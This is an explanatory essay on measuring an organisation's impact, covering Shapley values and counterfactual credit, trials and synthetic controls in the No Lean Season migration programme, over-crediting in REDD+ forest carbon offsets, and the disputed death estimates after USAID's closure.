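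Another commenter, Michael St Jules, pointed out that Shapley values always add up to the total value, so people who want to maximise the total can compare totals without calculating each organisation's share. Manheim accepted that Shapley values are ["the wrong tool"](S5) for this and edited the post. But Manheim replied that telling people to model counterfactuals better amounts to telling them to get the right answer, and doesn't explain how to cooperate. In Crisford's example, at least, the teams have the same goal and could agree on who should stay out.

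### Who counts, and what they would have done

The credit an organisation receives under the Shapley value depends on how the evaluator lists the participants. Sempere imagines an Indian state that spends $60 million to vaccinate 3 million people. A charity spends $100,000 on reminders, and another 500,000 people get vaccinated. With two participants, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the evaluator instead treats the government as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity becomes one of eleven participants and its share falls to about 45,000, at $2.20 each, although nobody has done anything differently. The charity's counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations in both cases.

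Dividing credit equally among the necessary parties gives organisations a reason to split up. If two charities are both necessary for a result, each gets half the credit. If one of them splits into two necessary parts, those parts get two-thirds between them. Equal division can also distort comparisons between fields, because a donation that depends on a hundred necessary parties will look much worse than one that depends on four. The 2026 essay adds that paying a person to deliver life-saving medicine would seem half as good as paying a robot, because only the person takes a share of the credit.

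Shapley values also do not measure effort. In one of Sempere's examples, a project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. One person could hear about the project and phone another, who then provides all the money and time, or the two could each provide half. The first person gets the same share of the credit either way, as long as the project would have failed without them.

Calculating Shapley values also requires the value of every possible group of participants, and most of these groups never existed. With eleven parties, counterfactual impacts require the actual outcome and eleven hypothetical ones, while Shapley values require 2,048 outcomes, including what four of the ten agencies would have achieved without the other six. Simplifying assumptions, such as Sempere's that every agency is essential, reduce the work, but the shares then mostly reflect those assumptions. Sempere acknowledges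 that nobody can observe, for example, the world without GiveWell, and that people could spend unlimited effort trying to model it.

### What evaluators do in practice

Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities, counts jointly caused donations in full. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, describes a donor who would give nothing if either Giving What We Can or GiveWell did not exist. Giving What We Can counts all of this donor's gifts, so that its incentive to work with such donors reflects the full amount at stake. It counts none of the gifts from a pledger who reports that GiveWell was the main influence and that Giving What We Can changed nothing. Whitfield says the goal is usefulness rather than "correct" attribution, and acknowledges that some readers will call this double counting.

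Giving What We Can, however, divides the credit for pledges. It estimates that an average 10% Pledge leads to about $15,000 in additional donations to effective charities. It recommends that whoever brings in the pledge, whether a partner organisation or Giving What We Can, should count $10,000. It counts the other $5,000 for supporting the pledger over the following years. If recruiters counted the full $15,000, they might spend nearly that much on winning a pledge and ignore the cost of the later support that makes it worth $15,000.

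Whitfield calls this split subjective and says it was meant to set good incentives and be easy to use. It happens to match the Shapley values if a pledge would still lead to $5,000 in donations without later support, since the recruiter's share would be the average of $5,000 and $15,000, or $10,000. If a pledge would lead to no donations without that support, the shares would be equal. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* kept the $10,000 figure but doubled the amount for recruiting someone to a temporary Trial Pledge to $2,000.

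Readers need to check which rule an organisation used to calculate a published figure. Mieux Donner, one of the groups that recruits pledgers, reports that it generated roughly $140,000 in "counterfactual" donations from more than 20 pledges, including thirteen 10% Pledges. At $15,000 each, those thirteen alone would come to $195,000, so Mieux Donner appears to have used the $10,000 share. Comparing this figure with another organisation's undivided total would make Mieux Donner look less effective than it is.

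Counterfactual impact is the better measure for deciding what to fund, provided the estimate covers everything that depends on the decision. If the ministry and charity C will run the vaccination campaign anyway, a grant to B for the same work adds nothing, even though B's Shapley value is 20. Funders who could affect each other's choices should compare the total impact of each joint plan open to them.

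Shapley values are better suited to dividing a reward, if the parties can agree beforehand on who counts as a participant and roughly what each group of participants could have done. Suppose a foundation offers a $120,000 prize for the campaign after both charities have helped deliver it. If the foundation paid by counterfactual impact, the ministry would receive all the money. Under Shapley values, the ministry would receive $80,000 and each charity $20,000, which would give the charities some reason to take part next time.

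## Using trials and matched sites as a comparison

Counterfactual impacts and Shapley values both depend on an estimate of what would have happened if somebody had been absent. When an organisation works with many people or places, an evaluator can base that estimate on a comparison group of people or places that the organisation did not reach. The hard part is finding a group that would have fared the same as those the organisation did reach, had it reached neither.

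People who join a programme usually differ from people who don't. In rural northern Bangladesh, wages fall and food prices rise every autumn before the main harvest, and many households send someone away to find work. Suppose a charity offers travel loans there, and 70 of every 100 borrowing households send a migrant, compared with 30 of every 100 other households. If 55 of the borrowing households would have sent someone anyway, the loans caused only 15 to do so. In general:

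Observed difference = effect on participants + difference there would have been anyway

Here 40 = 15 + 25. Statisticians call the 25 selection bias.

### Random assignment

In a randomised trial, researchers decide by lottery who gets the offer. The two groups then differ only by chance, so the selection bias is zero on average, and chance differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. The estimate is a simple subtraction:

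Effect of the offer = mean outcome with the offer − mean outcome without it

*Under-investment in a Profitable Technology* (Bryan, Chowdhury and Mobarak, 2014) describes a randomised trial of seasonal migration in Bangladesh. In 2008, the researchers offered randomly chosen households $8.50 to send someone away to work during the lean season. The trial involved 1,900 households in 100 villages, according to GiveWell's *Conditional Subsidies for Seasonal Labor Migration in Northern Bangladesh*. VoxDev's *The path to scale* reports that the offer raised the share of households sending a migrant from 36% to 58%. One and three years later, with no further payment, these households were still 8 to 10 percentage points more likely to send someone.

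If the offer did not discourage any household from sending a migrant, the 2008 figures imply that 36 of every 100 households would have sent one anyway, 22 did so because of the offer, and 42 would not have sent one either way. Nobody can tell which of the 58 households that sent a migrant did so because of the offer.

Those 22 households received most of the benefit. To estimate how much each of them gained, researchers divide the average gain among all households offered the money by the share that migrated because of the offer. For example, if average spending rose by 7% and the other households gained nothing, spending by the induced households would have risen by about 32% (7 ÷ 0.22). VoxDev reports that the households that benefited spent 30–35% more and ate 550 to 700 more calories per person per day.

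### Comparisons without a lottery

Often a conservation group chooses which forest to protect without randomising, and an evaluator arrives years later. The invented figures below show the hectares of forest lost each year at one protected site and two unprotected ones, with protection starting in year 3.

| Site | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | 12 | 16 | 11 |
| Unprotected A | 8 | 10 | 9 |
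| Unprotected B | 20 | 28 | 30 |

The method called difference-in-differences compares changes rather than levels:

Effect = (protected after − protected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

The protected site lost an average of 14 hectares a year in the first two years and 11 in year 3, a change of −3. Site A's losses stayed at 9, so comparing with A gives an effect of −3, or three hectares saved. Site B's rose from 24 to 30, so comparing with B gives −3 − 6 = −9, or nine hectares saved. Each answer relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without protection, losses at the protected site would have changed by the same number of hectares as at the comparison site. Nobody can check this for year 3, but earlier years give some indication. Between years 1 and 2, losses rose by four hectares at the protected site, two at A and eight at B, so neither looks like a good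 match.

A synthetic control is a weighted mix of comparison sites that reproduces the protected site's past. With w for each site's weight, and weights that are never negative and add up to one:

Effect = loss at the protected site − Σ (w × loss at each comparison site)

Two-thirds of A plus one-third of B gives losses of 12 and 16 hectares in the first two years, the same as the protected site. In year 3 the mix loses 16 hectares and the protected site loses 11, so the estimate is five hectares saved. This assumes that, without the project, the protected site would have kept matching the mix. A two-year match could be luck, so a longer history makes the estimate more credible. Researchers also run placebo tests, in which they apply the method to sites with no project and see how large a gap appears.

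All of these methods can give wrong estimates if the project affects the comparison sites. Suppose that loggers who had moved from the protected site cleared three of the nine hectares lost at A in year 3. Without the project, A would have lost six hectares, and the synthetic control would have lost 14. In that case, the project saved three hectares on its own land and none overall, but the evaluator would report that it saved five.

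### From an intervention to an organisation

The early migration trial measured the effect of a travel payment when researchers oversaw its delivery. Evidence Action, a charity that tests and expands anti-poverty programmes, turned the idea into No Lean Season, which offered small interest-free loans through a Bangladeshi partner organisation. In November 2017, GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity and estimated that it was about five times as cost-effective as giving people cash.

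At that point there were three trials. According to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status* (2018), the 2008 and 2014 trials had found increases in migration, income and consumption. The third, from 2013, had found no increase in migration, possibly because of political violence that year. GiveWell assumed that the full programme would cause 80% as much migration as the most successful version of the 2014 trial.

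During the 2017 lean season, No Lean Season offered loans to 158,155 households, up from 16,268 the year before, while researchers ran another randomised trial. They found no evidence of an effect on migration, income or food consumption. GiveWell lowered its 80% figure to 40%, which halved the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness, and withdrew its recommendation in 2018 with Evidence Action's agreement. GiveWell chose 40% by judging how much weight to give one large, recent failure against earlier successes.

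*Delegation Risk and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2023) reports on a further trial in 2018. Loan offers raised migration by 12 percentage points in the two districts where the early trials had taken place, but had no effect in the newly added districts next door, where households looked similar. The researchers estimated the effect in the early trials at 25 to 40 points, above the 22 first published for 2008.

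Their main explanation is that loan officers offered loans to the wrong households. An officer who lends to someone already planning to migrate is sure of a successful loan, but a household with no such plans may turn the loan down. An earlier draft, *External Validity and Implementation at Scale* (Mitchell, Mobarak and colleagues, 2022), reported that 85% of officers had a target number of loans in 2017. The programme dropped these targets in 2018, but only just over half of the households due to receive an offer remembered one. The households most likely to remember were those most likely to migrate anyway.

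In the 2008 figures, 36 of every 100 households are regular migrants and another 22 need a loan to migrate. If officers reach all 36 but only half of the 22, the effect falls from 22 percentage points to 11. This drop may not show up in the number of loans. In 2018, Mitchell and colleagues found that the rate of lending was no lower than in the early trials.

The researchers also tested whether large numbers of migrants competing for the same jobs had caused the decline. They left some villages without loans in areas where most villages had them, and migration from those villages rose slightly. Changes in the population since the early trials didn't explain the decline either.

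Evidence Action closed the programme in 2019. *We're Shutting Down No Lean Season, Our Seasonal Migration Program* cites the 2017 results and the loss of its local partner. Evidence Action had cut ties with the partner over bribery allegations that investigators could not corroborate. Rebuilding might have taken one or two years. Evidence Action stressed that migration subsidies might still work, which is reasonable because an intervention can be effective even if a particular organisation is badly placed to provide it.

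To get from a trial to an organisation's impact, an evaluator has to add several links. Suppose a charity offers loans to 100,000 households. An effect of 22 points would mean 22,000 additional migrants. With otherwise invented figures, the links might be:

- Place: half of the households live in districts where the offer has no effect, which leaves 11,000.
- Quality of delivery: officers reach only 60% of the households that need a loan, which leaves 6,600.
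- What governments would have done: there is a 25% chance that the government would have run an equally good scheme, which leaves 4,950.

A trial of the organisation's own programme at full scale accounts for where and how the programme is delivered, at least for the areas and years in the trial. It doesn't show what a government would have done if the organisation had never come to the region, because the comparison villages, which have no loans, are in a country where the organisation already works. Similarly, GiveWell could not have learned from any trial of bed nets how the Global Fund would respond to GiveWell's grant for the DRC.

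### Forest carbon and the price of a baseline

Forest carbon projects are paid according to a baseline. Under schemes known as REDD+ (reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation), a project that protects tropical forest can sell credits, each standing for one tonne of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere. Buyers use them to offset their own emissions. Leaving aside various deductions:

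Credits = tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare × (baseline deforestation − observed deforestation)

Satellites can measure actual deforestation, but the baseline in the first generation of projects was a forecast. Each project based its forecast on past deforestation in a reference area it chose, and the forecast usually stood for ten years. A project could therefore earn as much by adding a hectare to its baseline as by saving a hectare of forest. At 250 tonnes per hectare and $8 per credit, either is worth $2,000.

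In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, West, Wunder and colleagues (2023) compared such forecasts with synthetic controls for 27 projects in six countries. For each project, they placed 1,000 circles of the same size at random across the country and kept those whose surroundings had been losing forest at nearly the same rate as the project's surroundings. They then weighted these circles so that together they matched the project's earlier deforestation and land features.

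The version of West and colleagues' study published in *Science* covers 26 project sites and reports some reduction in deforestation at eight of them, according to a passage quoted in Verra's *A non-dogmatic critique of West et al. (2023)* (2023). For the 18 projects with enough public data, developers had forecast up to 89 million credits by 2020. West and colleagues estimated that 5.5 million of these, about 6%, corresponded to real reductions. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from the same projects to offset emissions.

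### The defenders' replies

Verra, which sets the rules for these projects and issues the credits, objected that the synthetic controls ignored local causes of deforestation and that some rested on a single circle. Researchers can also choose among many ways of building a synthetic control, so they could pick one that gives a convenient answer. Developers, who have money at stake, could do the same.

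Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023), one of whom sat on a Verra advisory group, made a more detailed case in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. Their best example is a rainforest project in the DRC that aimed to stop a logging concession from becoming active. Three of its four comparison circles were in savanna, the fourth was more than 600 km away, and none was in a logging concession.

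The carbon ratings firm Calyx Global defends the method in *The REDD controversy*, arguing that if a mix of sites matches a project's past rate and pattern of deforestation, it can predict the project's future wherever those sites are. But past deforestation doesn't reflect a concession that has yet to open, so this defence doesn't work for the DRC project.

Mitchard and colleagues also applied stricter tests of whether the synthetic controls tracked the project areas before the projects began, and 24 of 30 areas failed at least one. Dropping one step in the selection of circles reversed the result for seven areas. The estimate for a Colombian project changed from 7,000 hectares less deforestation than its control to 2,500 hectares more. There is therefore little reason to be confident in estimates for individual projects.

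The satellite data could also understate a project's success. If satellites detect a fraction d of true deforestation and wrongly flag a fraction f of intact forest as cleared, the measured difference between two areas of equal size is (d − f) times the true difference. For wet tropical forest, the data's creators put d at 0.83 and f at 0.002, so the measured difference is 83% of the true one. In drier parts of Africa, another study's figures were 0.19 and 0.08, so the measured difference would be only 11% of the true one.

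Finally, they found two calculation errors. West and colleagues had compared real reductions with forecast credits rather than the smaller number issued, and had understated the carbon saved per hectare. Correcting both errors raises the share of real credits from 6.1% to 9.8%. Correcting for satellite errors in wet forest as well would bring it to about 12%. Correcting the calculation errors alone still leaves about nine in ten credits unsupported, so the defenders' case depends mostly on the poor matches and the much larger satellite errors in dry forest.

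### Later estimates and new rules

Later work has mostly supported the claim that projects issued too many credits. *Tropical forest carbon offsets deliver partial gains amid persistent over-crediting* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic controls to study 52 projects in 12 countries. Forest preservation backed only 13.2% of the reported credits, according to Eos' *REDD results and realities*.

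*Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six evaluations of 44 projects. It found that 36 had reduced deforestation, although the reduction was statistically significant for only 12. Together the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 26.5), so about 9% of the claimed savings were real. This is close to Mitchard and colleagues' corrected figure. The evidence isn't wholly independent of the 2023 study, since West co-authored the 2026 paper and two of the six evaluations are West's.

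A few large projects produced much of the excess. Without the nine biggest issuers, the ratio falls to about 4.0. Swinfield and colleagues looked for the causes in 17 projects with enough data. The projects' reference areas were easier to reach and less forested than the projects themselves, so the reference areas were more exposed to clearing. Using these areas in place of matched ones raised the estimated saving from 0.20% of the forest per year to 0.64%. The developers had claimed 0.95%. The researchers attribute much of the excess to forecasting models, though they say how much each cause contributed is very uncertain.

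They also tested the satellite objection and found that a European dataset detected more deforestation inside projects than the developers' own maps did. This shows that the charge of over-crediting doesn't depend on the dataset West and colleagues used, but it doesn't confirm their figures, because those came from different data.

Defenders can still argue that researchers overlooked a local threat, such as a land dispute. Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues (2026), in *Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects*, calculated how strong such a threat would have to be to explain developers' excess claims. For 23 projects, developers had claimed 3.9 times as much avoided deforestation as the researchers estimated. An overlooked factor as strong as travel time to the site, the strongest influence the researchers could measure, would still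 leave 13 of the 23 projects with excessive claims, and one three times as strong would leave six. Overlooked threats could therefore explain the excess claims of some projects, but probably not the overall pattern.

Verra has since changed its rules. Under its VM0048 methodology, Verra forecasts deforestation for a whole jurisdiction, such as a province, and allocates a share to each project, as Verra's *REDD has never been easy* explains. Calyx Global notes that forecasts now last six years instead of ten. The first credits were about to appear in April 2026, according to Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026).

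This takes the choice of reference area away from the people who profit from it. But the baseline is still a forecast, and Swinfield and colleagues warn that governments may enrol when they expect deforestation to fall. Suppose two provinces have each been losing 100 hectares of forest a year. Without any new protection, one will lose 60 hectares next year and the other 140. If only the first enrols, with a baseline of 100, it earns credits for 40 hectares without doing anything. Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after measuring what happened in matched areas. Verra already allows a similar method for managed forests and has announced 18,326 such credits for a project in the Appalachians (Verra, 2025).

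The over-crediting matters more to companies that use credits to offset their emissions than to donors who want to protect forests. Donors can take some comfort from the 36 projects that reduced deforestation, but a company that emits 100 tonnes and buys 100 credits, of which nine are real, has added a net 91 tonnes to the atmosphere while reporting net emissions of zero.

### Effects that a comparison group can miss

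The evaluation specialist Elliot Stern also objects to relying on trials and comparison groups. In a 2015 guide quoted in BCcampus' *Impact evaluation*, he argues that experiments focus on intended, direct and primary effects, usually over a short period. In development work, effects may become clear only long after the funding ends. An organisation judged by such experiments has a reason to prefer work with quick, countable results.

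Trials can follow people for longer than they usually do. The first migration trial followed households for three years, and researchers have followed children from a deworming trial into adulthood. Trials can also detect unintended effects if researchers think to measure them. In January 2019 a truck fell on a shelter at a brick kiln in Bangladesh and killed 13 people. Five came from households in the No Lean Season programme, and four of those were boys aged 15 to 17. Evidence Action checked the data from three trials and found no evidence that the programme had increased underage migration. But a trial that can detect a 12-point rise in migration may be far too small to detect a rise in fatal accidents.

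Stern's objection is harder to answer when an organisation changes a national law or reforms a single ministry, because the only possible comparison may be with other countries, which differ in many other ways.

One alternative is theory-based evaluation, in which the evaluator writes out the steps by which a programme should work and looks for evidence of each. In contribution analysis, the evaluator also asks whether other causes could explain the result. In process tracing, the evaluator looks for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under its rivals. In realist evaluation, the evaluator asks which mechanisms work, for whom and in what conditions. These methods are better than a bare comparison of averages for explaining how a programme made a difference and judging whether it might work elsewhere.

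For the migration loans, the steps are the offer, acceptance, travel, work and better meals. Mitchell and colleagues compared several of these steps across the trials and found that the biggest drop was in the share of households accepting a loan. Once a household had accepted, the later steps went almost as before. From this comparison they could see where the programme had broken down, which they could not have learned from the overall effect on migration.

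However, checking the steps alone would not have revealed the failure. An evaluator could follow a regular migrant from the loan to the bus, the job and more food, and find that each step had happened as expected, even though the loan had changed very little. With a campaign for a new law, the evaluator can at least check whether officials had settled on the reform before the campaign began. If they hadn't, the campaign may well have contributed, but a funder who wants to know its counterfactual impact still has to estimate the chance that the law would have passed without it.

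## Removing the organisation, as happened to USAID

In 2025 the US government closed its main foreign aid agency, the US Agency for International Development (USAID). Evaluators can almost never observe what happens without an organisation of that size. Researchers had estimated how many lives USAID saved and forecast how many people would die without it, so the closure provides an imperfect test of those figures.

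USAID was founded in 1961. In the 2024 financial year it spent $32.5 billion, according to a breakdown by the Center for Global Development, a think tank. The largest items were humanitarian relief ($8.0 billion), economic support ($5.4 billion) and HIV/AIDS ($4.7 billion). The Trump administration suspended most foreign aid in January 2025 and announced in March that it would cancel 83% of USAID's programmes. It dissolved USAID as an independent agency on 1 July, and PBS News Hour marked the first anniversary with *Former USAID head says 'people are dying' after dismantling* (2026).

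Funding fell by much less than 83%. In the 2025 financial year, which began almost four months before the freeze, spending was 23% lower than the year before and commitments to future spending were 43% lower. Humanitarian commitments fell by 62%, while those for malaria rose by 44%. A good deal of USAID's work continued after the organisation was closed.

### The Lancet estimate

The best-known estimate, from a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, is that USAID prevented 91,839,663 deaths between 2001 and 2021, about 30 million of them among children under five.

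The researchers collected yearly data on 133 low- and middle-income countries. They sorted each country in each year into one of four levels of USAID spending per resident: under $1.97, $1.97 to $3.96, $3.97 to $7.09, and $7.10 or more. They then fitted a Poisson regression, a model for counts and rates in which each factor multiplies the expected death rate:

log(expected death rate) = country term + effect of spending level + effects of controls + terms for crisis years

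The country term, or fixed effect, accounts for whatever stays the same about a country, such as its geography, so the estimates come from changes within each country over time. The controls include income, piped water and health spending. The age-adjusted death rate was 6% lower at the second level of USAID spending than at the lowest, 9% lower at the third and 15% lower at the highest.

To convert these percentages into a number of deaths, the researchers set USAID's spending to zero everywhere, left every other variable as it was, and used the model to predict how many more people would have died. The result was 91.8 million, with a 95% confidence interval of 85.7 to 98.3 million. The interval covers uncertainty within the model but not the chance that the model is wrong.

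The forecast used the same effects to compare a future in which funding stayed at its 2023 level with one in which it fell by 83% in 2025 and then to zero until 2030. The second future had 14.1 million more deaths (8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among young children. About 1.8 million of the deaths would come in 2025. The study describes the second future as a worst case, but politicians and journalists often repeated the number without that qualification.

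### Is the effect real?

USAID's average spending per person roughly doubled over the period, while death rates fell in most of the world. Researchers can easily mistake the second trend for a result of the first. Suppose death rates fell from 12 to 10 per 1,000 in every country for reasons unrelated to aid, while USAID raised its spending in half of them from the lowest level to the highest. A model with a separate term for every year would show no effect, because death rates fell equally in both halves. Without those terms, the entire fall in the countries where spending rose would be attributed to USAID.

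The Lancet model is somewhere in between, since it has terms for a few crisis periods and controls that vary over time. The researchers also tried other sets of time variables and a matched difference-in-differences comparison, and still found an effect. They found no significant effect on deaths from injuries, which aid should hardly affect.

In the most widely read criticism, the libertarian magazine Reason's *Did USAID Really Save 90 Million Lives?* argues that the researchers tested 48 control variables without committing to a list in advance, so they could have chosen those that gave the answer they expected. Some controls are also things that USAID pays for. If the agency lays water pipes and the pipes save lives, a model that holds piped water constant leaves those lives out. This would make the estimate too low, but such controls can also create effects that aren't there. Reason also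 objects that the main model credits USAID with other donors' work, because countries that receive a lot of American aid tend to receive a lot from everyone else. This seems the most serious of the three complaints, as the main model does not measure other donors' aid.

An independent researcher tried to reproduce part of the study and posted the results online. The blog Heretical Insights relies heavily on them in *Did Elon Musk Kill Millions?*, which fiercely criticises the death estimates. The researcher used 129 countries and none of the study's control variables. With spending levels defined as in the original, the death rate at the highest level was about 14% lower, close to the published 15%. When the researcher instead ranked countries against each other within each year, the reduction was 6%. A negative binomial model, which allows death rates to vary more than a Poisson model does,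 gave 5%. Neither of the smaller effects was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The researcher suspected that the Lancet team had picked the settings that gave strong results. A commenter replied that a test with no controls, on deaths from all causes, has much less power to detect an effect on malaria or HIV, so it would be expected to give significant results under some settings and not others. The reply is fair, and the attempt doesn't show that anyone selected results. It does suggest that the size of the effect depends a lot on choices that reasonable statisticians disagree about, and the Lancet team did not publish the code that would let others check.

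### Could one agency have prevented 92 million deaths?

Reason's other objection needs only arithmetic. It adds up all the deaths that the world avoided because its death rate fell after 2001:

Deaths avoided = Σ population in year t × (death rate in 2001 − death rate in year t)

In 2001, 52.4 million people died worldwide, or 8.4 in every 1,000. The death rate was slightly lower in 2002, and if it had stayed at the 2001 level, another 370,000 people would have died that year. The same calculation gives 750,000 additional deaths for 2003 and 79 million over the whole period. If medicine, economic growth and all the world's aid together prevented only those 79 million deaths, USAID cannot have prevented 92 million.

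The journalist Kobe Yank-Jacobs replied that the world's population had aged, which hides some of the progress. For example, if 10% of a country's people are old, and 5 of every 1,000 younger people and 55 of every 1,000 older people die each year, the overall death rate is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 55 = 10 per 1,000. If 20% are old twenty years later and nothing else has changed, the rate is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 55 = 15. But if medicine has also cut the risk of death by a third at every age, the rate is still 10. Reason's formula would then give zero deaths avoided, although the true number is 5 per 1,000 people a year.

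Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) accepts this point and recalculates the total with death rates held constant at each age. The new total is 160 million, and 92 million is about 57% of it. Reason still considers that share absurd for an agency that supplied roughly a sixth of the world's official aid.

Neither 79 million nor 160 million is a ceiling, because both compare the world with its own past rather than with a world without USAID. The agency had been at work for forty years by 2001, so that year's death rate already reflected lives it was saving. It could also have prevented a rise in deaths, for instance from AIDS, which would not appear as a decline. But Heretical Insights points out that death rates had been falling since about 1950 and would probably have kept falling without USAID. The ageing reply therefore shows that the Lancet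 figure is possible, but the figure remains very hard to believe.

Another reason to doubt the study's estimate is that it implies more deaths in the 133 countries than occurred in the whole world. The study equates the 91.8 million with 7.0% of all deaths in those countries, which implies about 1.3 billion deaths in 21 years. Even at 60 million deaths a year, which is more than the average for the period, the world total would be 1.26 billion. A likely explanation is that the researchers multiplied age-adjusted death rates, which describe a standard population, by the size of real populations that were mostly younger. If the countries had 1 billion deaths, 7% would be 70 million rather than 91.8 million.

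In February 2026 a team from the same institutions published a similar study of aid from all donors. Devex's *Aid cuts could lead to millions of deaths by decade's end* (2026) reports that high levels of aid went with 23% lower mortality. Each study's percentage compares heavily aided countries with lightly aided ones, on a different scale of spending. The two percentages therefore aren't shares of one total, as they would have to be for Reason's argument that USAID alone cannot account for 15% if all aid together accounts for 23%. It is more likely that both studies partly measure the effect of getting a lot of aid from all donors, in which case neither isolates the effect of USAID.

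### Counting up from programmes

In March 2025 the Center for Global Development started from individual programmes instead, estimating how many lives US aid saves each year in five areas. Its estimates include aid that passes through bodies other than USAID. For HIV, it began with the 20.6 million people whose treatment the United States pays for. About 8% of them, or 1.65 million, would die each year without treatment. Dividing $6.4 billion of spending by that number gives $3,883 per life saved.

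| Area | Spending a year | Lives saved, gross | Cost per life, gross | Lives saved, net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS | $6.4 billion | 1,648,000 | $3,883 | 2,924,000 |
| Malaria | $1.4 billion | 293,000 | $4,826 | 1,161,000 |
| Tuberculosis | $0.7 billion | 306,000 | $2,150 | no estimate |
| Vaccines | $1.0 billion | 502,000 | $2,059 | 19,000 |
| Humanitarian and food aid | $9.8 billion | 549,000 | $17,835 | no estimate |

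The gross figures, which add up to 3.3 million lives saved a year, assume that nobody else would have paid. The net figures mostly compare death rates in countries that did and didn't receive the aid, so they allow for other funders stepping in. In principle the net figures are therefore the ones that measure counterfactual impact, but they are erratic. The net figure for vaccines is a twenty-sixth of the gross figure, while the one for malaria is four times the gross figure. The think tank thinks the high net figures may reflect wider benefits of the aid or may be wrong. It used the gross figures for its forecasts because other funders could not fill the gap quickly, which is a reasonable argument.

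The forecast divides the cut in spending by the cost of saving a life. In December 2025 the Center for Global Development (2025) applied this method to a full year of budget data. Health spending had fallen by $3.1 billion since 2024, which at $3,457 per life comes to about 900,000 lives. Humanitarian spending had fallen by $1.9 billion, which at $17,837 per life adds about 109,000. The total is only half as large if the cuts are measured from 2023, when health spending was lower.

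| Measure of the cut | Lives lost, compared with 2023 | Lives lost, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | 510,000 | 1,010,000 |
| Money committed | 670,000 | 1,600,000 |

News reports usually give these results as ranges, 500,000 to 1 million from lower spending and 670,000 to 1.6 million from lower commitments. The ends of each range come from different comparison years, and the ranges leave out the much greater uncertainty about the cost per life saved. For humanitarian aid, the think tank also estimated that cost from trials of food aid and links between malnutrition and death. This method gave $1.13 million per life instead of $17,835. At the higher cost, the 490,000 lives it associates with lower humanitarian commitments since 2024 would fall to fewer than 8,000.

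The forecast also relies on an average cost per life saved, so it is too high if officials cut the least useful work first. The Center for Global Development acknowledges this and says officials did give some priority to life-saving aid. It adds that part of the remaining money went on closing the agency, which might cost as much as $6 billion.

### What the data since the closure show

HIV treatment provides the clearest evidence. In its analysis of the 2025 financial year, the Center for Global Development reports that as many as 3.7 million people may have lost treatment under American programmes in the first months of 2025. By September, coverage was back to about its 2024 level. At a death rate of 8% a year, a twelve-month gap for 3.7 million people would cause about 300,000 deaths, and a three-month gap about 74,000. The true number could be lower still, because some of the apparent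 gap came from clinics that failed to report.

Treatment recovered even though funding did not. Spending from the main US account for global health was $3.8 billion in the second half of the 2025 financial year, down from $5.8 billion a year before. Programmes protected the drugs and their delivery, but cut staff by 22% and carried out 14 million fewer tests. With fewer tests, fewer people learn they need treatment, so some of the deaths may come years later.

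Heretical Insights quotes figures from UNAIDS, the UN's HIV programme, that show AIDS deaths falling from 600,000 in 2024 to 570,000 in 2025. Deaths might have fallen further without the cuts, but the figures limit how much harm the cuts can have done. A tracker run by Brooke Nichols of Boston University attributes about 159,000 adult deaths in one year to the disruption of American HIV programmes. For that to be right, AIDS deaths would have had to fall to roughly 411,000 without the disruption, a drop of almost a third in a single year.

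Many people nevertheless quoted the tracker's number in the summer of 2026, when a congressman's use of the Lancet forecast set off a public quarrel with Elon Musk, who had led the effort to close the agency. Reason reported the tracker's total on 30 July as 781,343 deaths. That figure is a projection of the cuts' effect in their first year, though it looks like a running count. It was made by multiplying assumed interruptions by assumed death rates.

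Most assessments from those months fell between the two camps. In a July interview with The New Yorker (2026), Atul Gawande, who had led USAID's global health work, cited an estimate of more than 700,000 deaths but was sure only that the toll was at least in the tens of thousands. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID’s demise?* (2026) concluded on 31 July that the number was lower than academics imagine and higher than Musk will admit. In August, Reason rejected the Lancet figures but called the tracker and the Center for Global Development's work serious attempts.

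By then the think tank itself had concluded from the 2025 data that deaths that year were probably much lower than it had forecast, except possibly in humanitarian emergencies. Center for Global Development's *The Washington Post’s Optimistic Read on Aid Cuts Doesn’t Hold Up* goes a little further and accepts that forecasts of hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths have most likely not come true so far. This deserves more weight than the same conclusion from a critic, because the think tank made some of those forecasts.

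Some of the evidence against the Lancet model is weak too. Reason notes that Egypt recorded 46,365 deaths in May 2025, which was fewer than in May 2024 and well below the roughly 58,000 that Reason calculates the model implied. But USAID spent only $200 million in Egypt in 2024, less than $2 per person, and its spending there fell by 12% in 2025. In the Lancet model, even a drop from the highest level of spending to the lowest raises the death rate by only 18% (1 ÷ 0.85). Egypt's death count would therefore probably be much the same whether or not the model were right.

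Reports from the places that lost most are more alarming. Capital & Main describes a surge in malaria deaths in northern Cameroon after medicine supplies broke down, and a 361% rise in cholera deaths in the DRC after USAID-funded water programmes in Goma stopped. However, a rebel army captured Goma in the same month that the US government froze the money, and war also spreads cholera. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children whose parents believe that the loss of American-funded care contributed to their deaths, including a ten-year-old Nigerian boy who died of an asthma attack. Such cases are good evidence against the claim that nobody died from the cuts, but they can't show how many people did.

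### Why the closure is an imperfect experiment

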